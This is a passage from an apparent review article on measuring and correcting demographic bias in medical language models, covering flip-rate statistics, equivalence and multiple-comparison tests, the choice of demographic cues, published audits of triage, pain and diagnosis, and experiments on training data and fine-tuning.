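For a yes-or-no decision, a short derivation gives the relation between bias and the flip rate. Let p be the probability that the model refers the patient to the emergency department in one version of a case, and q the probability in the other. Two independent runs, one per version, disagree if the first is a yes and the second a no, or the reverse:

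flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its floor, and the floor of the second is 2q(1 − q). The mean of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², so

expected flip rate = mean floor + (q − p)²

Suppose the model refers the patient to the emergency department with probability 0.5 in one version and 0.6 in the other. The floors, meaning how often two runs of the same version disagree, are 0.50 and 0.48, with a mean of 0.49. The flip rate between the two versions is 0.50. The ten-point difference in referrals therefore adds only one point to the flip rate, which is too small to notice in a study of ordinary size.

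Measuring the floor for only one version can hide the bias entirely. In this example, the first version's floor is 0.50, the same as the flip rate, so the test shows no bias. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the flip rate is 0.46 and the first version's floor is 0.48, so a biased model appears to change its answers less often than chance alone would produce.

The equation also implies that a correction can lower the flip rate without reducing bias. If a new prompt makes the model more decisive and moves the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 1.0, the flip rate drops from 50% to 10%, but the gap between the probabilities is still ten percentage points. Anyone who reports a falling flip rate as a reduction in bias also needs to report the floors before and after the correction.

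### Testing for direction

A flip rate also discards the direction of each change. If 25 of 300 cases flip, a split of 13 favouring the man and 12 favouring the woman shows no sign of bias towards either, but a split of 18 to 7 is a sign of bias towards the man. McNemar's test uses only the cases that flip to calculate how likely such a split would be without bias. Each flip would then be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 7 would happen about 4% of the time. The test needs only one run per version and no separate estimate of the floor, because a model's random changes of answer are equally likely to favour the man or the woman.

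McNemar's test needs many cases to detect a bias reliably. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a bias that added ten percentage points to the probability of an action in every case. The test detected it in 15% of simulated studies with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When the bias added ten points in half the cases and subtracted ten in the other half, the test detected it only 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. To find effects that cancel out like this, testers need to run each version of a case many times and estimate the effect for each case separately.

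Running each case more times cannot make up for having too few cases. Ten runs of the kidney-stone case measure how a model handles that case, but not how it handles patients in general. Young and Matthews therefore average the runs within each case before doing any statistical tests in their larger study. They point out that with six cases, their method cannot produce a p-value below 0.031, however often each case is run. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference.

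### The choice of cue

A test's result can depend on which demographic cue the tester uses. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts asking three models for advice on health, salaries and the law. The health prompts described symptoms and asked whether to seek care. The researchers signalled race in four ways, and separately had each model guess the user's race.

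| Cue for a Black user | Example | Llama 3.1 guessed "Black" | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | A note that the user is a Black male | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | A question about converting a Cadillac to electric power | Under 2% | Under 2% |

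In eight of the nine combinations of three topics and three models, Black users came out ahead with at least one cue and white users with another, and the 95% intervals of the two results did not overlap. The count was also eight for sex. Tonneau and colleagues then used the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference. A single-cue test gave the opposite direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. The majority may be wrong, so these are rates of disagreement rather than error, but they are high enough to make a conclusion based on one cue unreliable.

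Part of the explanation is that cues differ in strength. They also carry other information. A dialect changes grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds length and a topic. The third model, OLMo 2, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other two. Dialect can evidently change advice without the model classifying the user by race. An instruction to disregard the patient's race might therefore not help a patient whose dialect changes the answer.

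Weeber and colleagues compared six cues to a user's identity in seven models, over 24 combinations of task and personal characteristic. When users stated their own race, sex or age, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. When a name appeared in the model's standing instructions, they differed significantly in one. When the cue was earlier conversations with real people, which the researchers consider the most realistic of the six, they differed significantly in nine. The researchers suggest that a model may treat a stated identity as a request to tailor the answer. A test that relies only on stated identities could therefore overstate the bias most users encounter, and still miss how models respond to users who write in a dialect.

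Names need particular care because each one is also associated with age and social class. With only one name per group, researchers can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex in their own cases and ten in a second set. Tonneau and colleagues took 50 per combination from each of three lists. The lists had few names in common, but they shifted the models' answers in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.99). A large enough set of names therefore gives stable results for names, but those results don't show how models respond to dialect or labels.

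### Chance findings and claims of no difference

A test with several identities, decisions, cues and models soon involves hundreds of comparisons. Young and Matthews' second study had 1,386. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, that many comparisons would produce about 69 false positives even if there were no bias, so the threshold has to be stricter. None of the study's comparisons met the stricter threshold.

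Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. With seven comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next below 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × k/m and accepts every result up to the last one that passes, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for a broad search whose findings will be checked again, but a claim that a particular bias correction works should be tested with Holm's method because it is stricter.

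Many audits report a special bias against a combined identity, such as Black women, when it fares worse than either identity alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM GerryMandering* that two ordinary biases can produce this result by adding up. They made 150 artificial datasets in which identities had separate effects but no extra effect in combination, and tested 738 pairs of identities in each. The usual criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. Comparing each pair with the sum of its separate effects cut that to 0.09. The added-up bias still harms the patient, but removing the two separate biases would fix it. A true interaction would remain, so the distinction matters when choosing a correction.

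A test may be too small to detect a real gap, so a non-significant result does not show that there is none. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any gap is small. The tester first sets a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then tests both whether the true gap is above the negative margin and whether it is below the positive one. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of five percentage points, an interval from −1 to +4 passes, but one from −3 to +9 leaves the question open, even though both include zero.

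The tester has to justify the margin and set it before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of five points on substantive grounds and repeats the test at three and seven. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin taken from the data shows only how large an effect the study can exclude. Young and Matthews use a margin of one point on a pain scale of 0 to 10, half the change that clinicians consider important. They concede that this is generous, because the two-point figure describes changes within patients with chronic pain, not differences between groups.

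A null result is more convincing if the test has detected a known bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) varies names in hiring, lending and medical triage. It plants disparities in its triage data and checks that the analysis recovers them. It also reports the smallest effect each form of the test can detect.

### When a model does the scoring

Free-text advice can't be counted as yes or no answers, so researchers often have a second model score it, as Weeber and colleagues did for the one open-ended task in their study. The judge model's scores vary somewhat even when it scores the same answer again, and they may be biased if the answer mentions the patient's identity. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats a new version of the judge as a change of measuring instrument. If the judge changes between the rounds before and after a correction, the scores can change even if the medical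 model stays the same.

Evaluators should score all the answers together, in random order, using one version of the judge and removing identity wherever possible. Clinicians should also score a sample. Having a model assess its own conduct is even weaker than using a separate judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose agent reports whether its own notes contain stigmatizing language, treat those reports as descriptive only.

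### Testing a correction

A hospital that wants to know whether a new instruction reduces bias in its triage model needs four versions of every case: the patient as a man and as a woman, each with and without the instruction. Each version should be run several times, with all the runs mixed in random order over the same period, so that an unannounced change to the model isn't mistaken for an effect of the instruction. Almost any added text can change a model's answers, so two more versions, one with the patient as a man and one as a woman, should include a neutral instruction of similar length.

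For each case, the hospital subtracts the gap without the correction from the gap with it, then averages the results over all cases. Young and Matthews use this subtraction to compare the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, and it works equally well for a correction. To get an interval for the average, they redraw the cases at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the average each time.

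Suppose the model refers 70% of the men and 60% of the women to the emergency department without the instruction, and 72% and 69% with it. The gap, women minus men, goes from −10 points to −3, a change of +7. If the confidence interval for the change runs from +2 to +12, the instruction has narrowed the gap. If it runs from −1 to +15, the instruction may have had no effect on the gap. Testing each gap separately for significance doesn't show whether the gap changed. A gap of −10 with an interval from −19 to −1 is significant and a gap of −7 with an interval from −16 to +2 is not, yet they differ by only three points.

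Measuring how much a correction changes a gap takes far more cases than finding the gap. The change is the difference between the gaps before and after the correction, so it includes the noise in both. If that noise is independent, the number of cases needed doubles. Halving a ten-point gap is also a change of only five points, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cases. A hospital with just enough cases to find the ten-point gap would therefore need about eight times as many to show that a correction had halved it.

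Studies should report each group's accuracy alongside the gap, both before and after the correction. Otherwise, a correction that narrows the gap only by making the model less accurate for the better-served group will look like a success. A finding of "no significant loss" in accuracy can also be weak evidence, because a small study can miss a real loss. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that shrinking a model does not reduce its accuracy, and labels a claim underpowered if the study had fewer test items than an equivalence test with a two-point margin would need. Claims about bias corrections should be checked in the same way. If a correction changes whether the model is right on 10% of questions, standard formulas show that a test with a two-point margin needs about 2,100 questions for 80% power. With 150 questions, the study could reliably detect only a change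 in accuracy of seven points or more.

The test should also include groups, cues and cases that the developer did not use to design the correction. A developer who adjusts an instruction until the answers for "Black" and "white" patients match has fitted it to those two words. The evidence on cues gives little reason to expect the same result for names or dialect, so the developer should hold some of these back until the correction is final. The developer should also report the results for each cue in a separate row, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because an average over cues can hide worse results for one of them.

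Some errors do more harm than others. For example, a model might miss 5 emergencies in 100 cases and send 20 patients to hospital needlessly. After a correction, it might miss 8 and send 8 needlessly. Errors would fall from 25 to 16, but if a missed emergency counts ten times as much as a needless visit, the weighted total would rise from 70 to 88. The correction does more harm than good whenever a missed emergency counts more than four times as much as a needless visit. Clinicians should choose the weights before the test, and publishing the break-even point lets readers apply their own weights.

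None of these measures can detect a fault in the reference answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that clinical rules come from the same health system whose disparities the researchers want to measure, so a model that stays within those rules but undertreats every group equally shows no gap and no error. Studies of patient outcomes are needed to show whether patients fare better.

The hospital has to repeat the test after every model update, because an update can alter the floor, the gap and the model's response to the correction. A supplier can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues could not independently confirm which versions of the two hosted models in their main comparison had produced the answers. Running a smaller fixed set of cases on a schedule can help detect changes that the supplier did not announce.

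### What to report

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical studies. For a correction, the most useful entries cover the model's name and version, the prompts, settings such as temperature and, for a closed model, the date on which it gave its answers. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test of the uncorrected model. Authors should also state what data they used to develop their prompts, so that readers can tell whether the test cases were new to the correction. They should report the qualifications of any people who judged the answers and how far those people agreed, and describe any models that labelled the data. Other entries cover results after a model update and fairness in interpreting the findings.

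TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline, not a measure of quality, so a badly designed test can satisfy it. It mentions output consistency but has no specific entry for an instability floor. A study of a correction should also report this floor for each decision under both identities, before and after the correction.

Published studies often do not meet even the existing checklists' standards for fairness. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* assessed 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that few addressed fairness or bias and many left out details of their prompts. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* applied TRIPOD+AI, the parent guideline, to nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports. One fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not mention fairness.

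## What audits of medical models have found

Audits test models without trying to correct them, and their estimates of bias vary widely. When researchers varied only a patient's stated race, models' pain ratings barely changed in one 2026 audit, but the rate of depression diagnoses differed by 46 percentage points in another. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked the models to do and how they described the patient.

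Two early audits tested commercial chatbots from 2023. Young and Matthews report that Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four models nine questions about racial myths in medicine, repeating each question five times. Every model repeated some debunked claims, and the answers varied between repetitions. Zack and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 wrote stereotyped patient cases. Omar, Sorin and colleagues note in their systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), that GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

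### A thousand emergency cases, each with 32 patients

Mahmud Omar, the review's first author, also led a much larger audit, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where the team works, reports that the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case appeared with 32 patient backgrounds while the clinical details stayed the same. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic, and that the backgrounds varied in race, income, housing, gender identity and other characteristics. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

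The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones. Some also recommended mental health evaluations based on the patient's identity rather than symptoms. According to *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same audit also found that models recommended urgent care or invasive procedures for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often than clinical reasoning supported.

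The income gap resembles the familiar pattern in which poorer patients get less care, but the models recommended extra urgent care for Black patients. A model that simply copied the undertreatment in the fracture study that Hoffman and colleagues cite would do the opposite. Unnecessary invasive procedures also harm patients, and a correction that assumed disadvantaged patients always receive too little care would lead to more of them.

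Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions "occasionally". With 1.7 million outputs, even a difference too small to matter to any patient can be statistically significant. This audit is therefore better evidence that the effects exist and run in the reported direction than that they are large.

### No detectable racial gap in pain care

In Young and Matthews' November 2026 audit, by contrast, none of the second study's 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The first study gave six cases to four small open models. The second used 24 configurations of 17 models, each configuration being one model at one reasoning setting, and added 50 cases that a clinical expert had written for an older dataset, Q-Pain. Both studies compared each patient with a white man who had the same case.

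The results are good evidence that any difference in pain ratings is small. All 574 differences in the second study were equivalent to zero within the one-point margin. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and all but one of the 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. With only six cases, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups. The gap in painkiller treatment between Black and white patients in the fracture study was 17 points, so the first study could have missed a disparity as large as the one in human care. The second study provided stronger evidence. On the Q-Pain cases, all but 9 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within ten points. But in 9 of the 17 configurations that answered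 those cases, the model offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so the cases were too clear-cut to leave much room for bias.

When Young and Matthews corrected for multiple comparisons within each configuration, six differences remained statistically significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to white men. All six differences came from cases that stated the patient's race rather than suggesting it only through a name. Young and Matthews conjecture that safety training has taught models to respond with care when race is stated, though they did not test this.

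The researchers used two names for each group. Google's gemma3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of white men, and nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups scored 0.13 points higher than he did, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh, the second white man. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against white men. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they treat this result as a warning about method.

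Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. One model recommended the high opioid dose for a white man in 6% of its responses, while another recommended it for the same man in 93%. Results also differed between two copies of the same model, Gemma 3. A copy on an outside company's servers recommended the high dose about 24 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own machine. The two setups also differed in software and prompt format, so compression may not be the cause. Correcting for race would not remove these differences, and a hospital that audits one configuration learns little about another.

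### Questions written to provoke bias

In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for bias that ordinary label swaps miss. They started with 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, dropped those in which race, sex or income might affect the right answer, and removed all demographic details from the remaining 801. A model then wrote a description of the patient intended to provoke bias, and a second step added it to the case. GPT-4o mini answered the new version, and if its answer matched its answer to the neutral case, the pipeline could rewrite the description up to twice. Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, checked the results and edited fewer than 100 of the 4,806 versions.

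Xiao and colleagues compared their results with those published for CPV, an earlier dataset that changes only the label. Each figure below is the difference in accuracy between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Model | Label swap (CPV) | Provocative description (AMQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| White and Black | GPT-4o | 4.2 | 18.7 |
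| Male and female | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.5 | 16.9 |
| Male and female | GPT-4o | 1.5 | 14.1 |

In a separate comparison of five models, the gap between privileged and unprivileged patients ranged from just over 10 points for GPT-4.1 to more than 28 for the worst model. The dataset is now called FairMedQA. Young and Matthews cite a later result in which the gap was 3 to 19 points across twelve models.

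These gaps come from descriptions written to provoke bias, so they probably overstate the gaps that ordinary notes would produce. The pipeline rewrote descriptions that failed to change an answer, which favours distracting ones. The model writing them may also have made poor patients' backgrounds more distracting than rich patients', in which case part of the gap is due to distraction rather than the patient's group. Still, real notes contain social details that a one-word swap leaves out, so a correction that removes the 1-point gap but leaves the 20-point one achieves little.

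### When the case leaves room for doubt

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 vignettes and asked ten model configurations to give a single diagnosis for each. Half of the vignettes plainly described anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict food and fear gaining weight. The other half were ambiguous. In one of these, the patient has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event, is withdrawn, and denies being preoccupied with food. A header gave the patient's sex, race, age, income, English proficiency and type of area.

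The models diagnosed anorexia in almost all of the clear cases, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 25% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of white patients, 16% of Black patients and 7% of Latino patients. McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with depression, but that figure is an odds ratio. Based on the observed rates, they were 2.5 times as likely.

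Some of the results match a known failing of clinicians, who tend to miss anorexia in people who don't fit the stereotype of a thin, white, affluent girl. Other results contradict that stereotype. The models diagnosed anorexia less often in women (18%) than in men (30%), and in 720 answers about white women they never diagnosed depression. A correction designed around the human stereotype would therefore have made some of these biases worse.

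The ambiguous cases have no agreed answer, and the sample case fits depression at least as well as anorexia. The gap shows that identity affected the diagnosis, but not which group got the worse diagnosis, so it is not obvious what a correction should aim for. All the cases are variations on one story in three writing styles, so the narrow confidence intervals apply more to that story than to psychiatric diagnosis in general. Asking for one diagnosis with no explanation may have exaggerated the effect, because a model that gives depression a slightly higher probability than anorexia cannot report both.

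### Assumptions about risk and wording in explanations

Some audits test a model's assumptions about groups rather than its decisions about patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues asked seven public chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two healthy ten-year-olds was at higher risk of obesity, "all other conditions" being equal. The chatbots picked the low-income child over the high-income one in 40 of 42 decisions. Most also picked Black and Hispanic children over white children in most of the areas tested, such as diet and sleep.

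Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, and low income is one of its most consistent predictors. A model that uses those rates when it has no other information is arguably answering correctly. The audit shows that chatbots make these associations, which become a bias in care if the chatbots apply them to a child whose weight, diet and family history are already in the record.

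The chatbots' choices between urban and rural children are harder to defend as epidemiology. Western chatbots tended to pick the rural child and Chinese ones the urban child, although every question was in English, so the assumptions a patient encounters may depend on which country's chatbot they use. When the researchers gave both children the same risk factor, such as four hours of screen time a day, 52% of the urban-rural choices changed, compared with 19% of the income choices.

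A model can also change its explanation without changing its answer. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check six models' explanations of their exam answers for possible stereotypes, meaning unsupported remarks about matters such as a patient's lifestyle, pain perception or likelihood of taking medicine as prescribed. It raised 3,128 flags. OpenBioLLM changed its answers most often when the patient's identity changed, but GLM had the highest rate of flagged explanations, so counting changed answers alone would have missed much of the possible stereotyping in GLM's explanations.

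The severity of that problem is uncertain because no clinician checked the flags, and 1,932 of them (62%) fell into a category called "Other". The concern is still reasonable, since a doctor who reads that a patient probably won't take the tablets may act on that prediction even when the model's recommendation is sound.

### Why the audits disagree

The eating disorder audit gives the most direct evidence that measured bias depends on the task, because the same models with the same patient labels showed almost no difference between groups in clear cases and a very large one in ambiguous cases. When the details of a case don't determine the answer, a model can rely on whatever it associates with the patient's group. This helps reconcile the eating disorder results with the pain audit, where many of the opioid decisions were close to unanimous. A correction tested only on clear cases may therefore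 look successful because there was nothing to correct. A useful test needs borderline cases, ideally ones where clinicians have agreed which answers are acceptable.

The contrast between CPV and AMQA suggests that the cue also matters, although the two datasets were built separately and some of the difference may come from the questions. In another adversarial test that Young and Matthews cite, experts judged a third of GPT-4o's answers about palliative care to be biased.

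Audits may also be wrong to concentrate on race and sex. The pain audit varied only those two attributes, so its null result doesn't cover income or housing, where the emergency audit found differences. Young and Matthews cite research in which a single stigmatizing sentence changed triage decisions, and an outcome-based study in which homelessness and psychiatric history led to harm but race did not.

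Newer models seem less biased on some tasks. Q-Pain found differences in treatment between combinations of race and sex in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews ran the same clinical cases on recent models and found no general disadvantage for minority patients or women. The dataset has been public since 2021, so recent models may have seen it in training, though the patient's identity is added anew each time the cases are run. In AMQA, GPT-4.1 also had a smaller gap between patient groups than the older GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

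But bias persists in some newer or more capable models. Most of the models in the eating disorder audit were old by 2026, yet the less capable version in each family was not reliably more biased. The largest difference between Black and white patients in depression diagnoses came from Mistral's advanced model, and the smallest from Llama's basic one. The obesity audit found that chatbots from around the start of 2026 still made consistent assumptions about race and income.

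Some of the remaining disagreement is statistical. In Deb Purkayastha and colleagues' audit, 20.3% of answers changed, which is within the range of instability floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. In the emergency triage audits that Young and Matthews cite, swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, and these figures also need to be compared with instability floors. In the pain audit, changing the patient typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

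That half-point excess over the floor is less reassuring than it seems. The excess is only about the square of the gap, so a seven-point difference in treatment would produce it. The equivalence tests on the size and direction of each gap better support Young and Matthews' conclusion.

### What the systematic reviews count

Findings are more uniform in systematic reviews than in the audits. Omar and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2018 and July 2024 and included 24. They report that 22 found bias, including 15 of the 16 that studied gender and 10 of the 11 that studied race or ethnicity.

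Those totals seem inconsistent with the review's own list of studies. It describes three as finding no discernible or significant bias and a fourth as finding minimal bias, which would leave 20 of 24 that found bias. Two of the three null results concern race or ethnicity, so the count for that category should be at most 9 of 11. Many of the 24 studies also have little to do with patient care, such as those on recommendation letters, legal text and the adjectives that Spanish-language models attach to men and women. The review shows that researchers who looked for bias in language models usually found some, but it does not show how often a medical model treats two patients differently.

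The studies also vary in quality. Only 8 of the 24 met every applicable criterion on the reviewers' checklists, and 7 either did not account for confounding factors or left it unclear whether they had. Omar and colleagues warn that studies that found no bias are less likely to be published, so the share of published studies that report bias is probably too high.

In a later review, *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025) covered more studies and reached a stronger conclusion on similar evidence. They searched up to January 2025, included 38 studies and called bias "pervasive and systemic", although they cite four studies that found no significant bias. Neither they nor Omar and colleagues pooled the results into an average effect, because the studies measured such different things. None of the 38 studies directly assessed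 bias in a deployed system.

The later review also uses the word "bias" loosely. One of its examples is a study in which Gemini was more likely than GPT-4 to recommend strong opioids, which is a difference between models rather than between patients. The description matches a study of 40 hospital cases that Young and Matthews discuss, in which race and sex did not affect either model's pain ratings or opioid recommendations. If it is the same study, the review presents a null result on demographic bias as an example of harm. Young and Matthews also cite a scoping review of 92 studies that again describes bias as pervasive.

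Far fewer studies have tested ways to correct bias. Omar and colleagues found seven among the 24 studies they reviewed, four using prompts and three using debiasing algorithms, and report that six of the seven reduced disparities. The largest figure they quote, a 63.9% reduction in a measure of gender bias, comes from applying a debiasing algorithm to BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, for predicting emotions. The other two algorithms were tested on legal text and on filling in missing words.

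Among the prompting studies, two aimed at social stereotypes in general. Another got GPT-3.5 to generate a more varied set of patients in teaching cases for medical students. Only one of the seven studies dealt with advice to patients. It tailored its prompts to demographic groups and reported a possible age bias in urgent care recommendations rather than an improvement. So none of the six successful studies showed that a correction had made a decision about a patient fairer.

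## Experiments on training data and fine-tuning

A developer who suspects that a model learned its bias from its training text can rebalance the text (add or repeat records from under-represented groups), filter out biased passages, or add copies of each case that change the patient's identity but keep the answer.

Adding a copy of each training case with the patient's demographic identity swapped makes that identity useless for predicting the answer. Suppose a training set contains 100 chest-pain cases about men, 60 of which end in emergency referral, and 100 about women, 40 of which do. A model trained on these cases predicts the outcome better if it lowers the probability of referral for women. After the developer adds the sex-swapped copies, the set has 200 cases about men and 200 about women, and 100 of each end in referral, so the word "woman" no longer helps the model predict the outcome.

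Rebalancing alone does not change the pattern. If the developer repeats the women's cases until there are 1,000 of them, 40% still end in referral. Extra records help with a different problem, where a model has too few examples of a group to learn from.

Equalizing the number of patients of each race also doesn't fully balance real hospital data. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) found that insurance coverage, age and recorded diagnoses differ between combinations of race and gender. For example, the median age in the data was 57 for Asian women and 62 for Asian men, a larger gap than in other racial groups. Repeating Asian patients' records until there are as many as white patients' records preserves such differences.

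Choosing better sources doesn't remove bias. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes HC4, a curated health collection of 89 billion tokens, and compares models trained on it with models trained on general web text. The HC4 models over-prescribed opioids for American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern and North African patients and under-prescribed them for elderly patients. Some caution with elderly patients may be justified, because opioids are riskier for them. The models trained on web text showed different patterns, so curation changed which groups the bias affected.

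### Does bias follow the counts in the text?

The case for rebalancing training data is strongest if a model's associations follow the frequencies in that data. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-Care* using the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. They counted how often each of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of a word for a racial or gender group. They then measured the probability that each model in two families trained only on the Pile assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", in ten wordings.

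This gave two rankings of the groups for every disease, one from the counts and one from the model. For 15 diseases, official US figures supplied a third. Chen and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings and 0 means no relation.

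The models' rankings matched the counts only loosely. White people came first in the counts for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models often ranked another group first. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while Indigenous people held that position in the counts for 86. For gender, larger models matched the counts less closely. The models' rankings were still usually closer to the counts than to the official figures, with which their rank correlation (tau) was near zero.

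The design may partly explain that near-zero result. The sample sentence describes who the patients usually are, whereas the official figures are rates within each group. Most Americans with a common disease can be white even if the rate is highest among Indigenous people. The counts are also noisy because they include phrases such as "white blood cells". Chen and colleagues tried software that separates such uses but found it too slow for so much text.

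Chen and colleagues also checked whether later training corrected the associations. In versions of Llama 2, a general model from 2023, supervised fine-tuning and one form of preference optimization left the order of racial groups almost unchanged. Further training on medical text changed it more, but no method brought the rankings closer to real disease rates. The associations also varied with the language of the sentence. The Llama and Mistral models, for example, favoured women in Chinese and men in French. Chen and colleagues suspect that the original mix of training text matters more than anything done afterwards.

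GPT-4's output likewise differed from the counts in at least one instance. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) found that text about tuberculosis mentioned Hispanic people far less often than real case numbers would suggest. When the researchers had GPT-4 write tuberculosis cases, Hispanic people made up a larger share than they did in the text.

Soetan reached a stronger conclusion in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (June 2026). ClinicalBERT is an older, smaller kind of model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, and its developers trained it on notes from one US hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "black female", and measured how the probability of words like "refused", "agitated" and "agreed" changed relative to "white male". Soetan then checked whether each change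 ran in the same direction as the word's frequency in notes about that group.

Of 32 significant associations, 21 (65.6%) were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the data, as were 12 of the 15 for Black patients. For example, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, yet the model made it less probable for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of this bias itself, so rebalancing the data is unlikely to be enough.

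The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it look. The paper's tables list 17 significant associations, not 32. One concerns white women, who have no separate word count. Of the other 16, 13 contradict the word frequencies, so the pattern still holds, but some of the counts seem to be tiny. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, as one would expect if their notes totalled about 2,100 words, because a single mention would then be a rate of 4.76. The same reasoning gives about 2,400 words for Hispanic patients and 13,000 for Black patients. If these totals are right, 7 of the 13 contradictions depend on a difference of less than one mention. The evidence is stronger for "refused" in Black patients' notes, with about 20 mentions compared with the 10 expected at the white rate.

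Soetan also took each patient's race from the hospital's administrative tables, which were not part of the model's training text. Clinical notes often omit race, as did most of the discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace studied. If the notes rarely recorded patients' race, the model had little chance to learn to associate "refused" with Black patients, however often nurses used the word about them. ClinicalBERT also began as BERT, a model trained on general text, and may have inherited its associations from that text, even if they contradict the hospital's word counts.

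Equal counts in rebalanced training data do not guarantee equal treatment, and changing the last body of text a model is trained on may leave associations from an earlier one in place. Neither study retrained a model on rebalanced data, so neither shows that rebalancing fails. Soetan's counts also point to a risk in filtering. A filter that deleted every sentence containing "refused" would remove about twice as much from notes about Black patients as from the same amount of text about white patients, and some of those refusals are clinically important.

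### Fine-tuning on cases with swapped identities

In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2025) retrained a model using copies of training examples with the labels swapped. They also created CPV, the label-swap dataset on which GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o showed small gaps.

They used a series of difficult cases from *JAMA* and its sister journals, each with a description of about 250 words, a question and four possible answers. From 1,734 cases published between 2013 and 2024, they removed those about pregnancy and women's health and those that already stated the patient's ethnicity. They rewrote the rest to vary the patient's gender (male, female or unspecified) and ethnicity (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or unspecified). They used cases up to 2020 for training and those after 2022 for testing, so no test case was a copy of a training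 case. The test set had 96 original cases, or 1,520 with all the variations.

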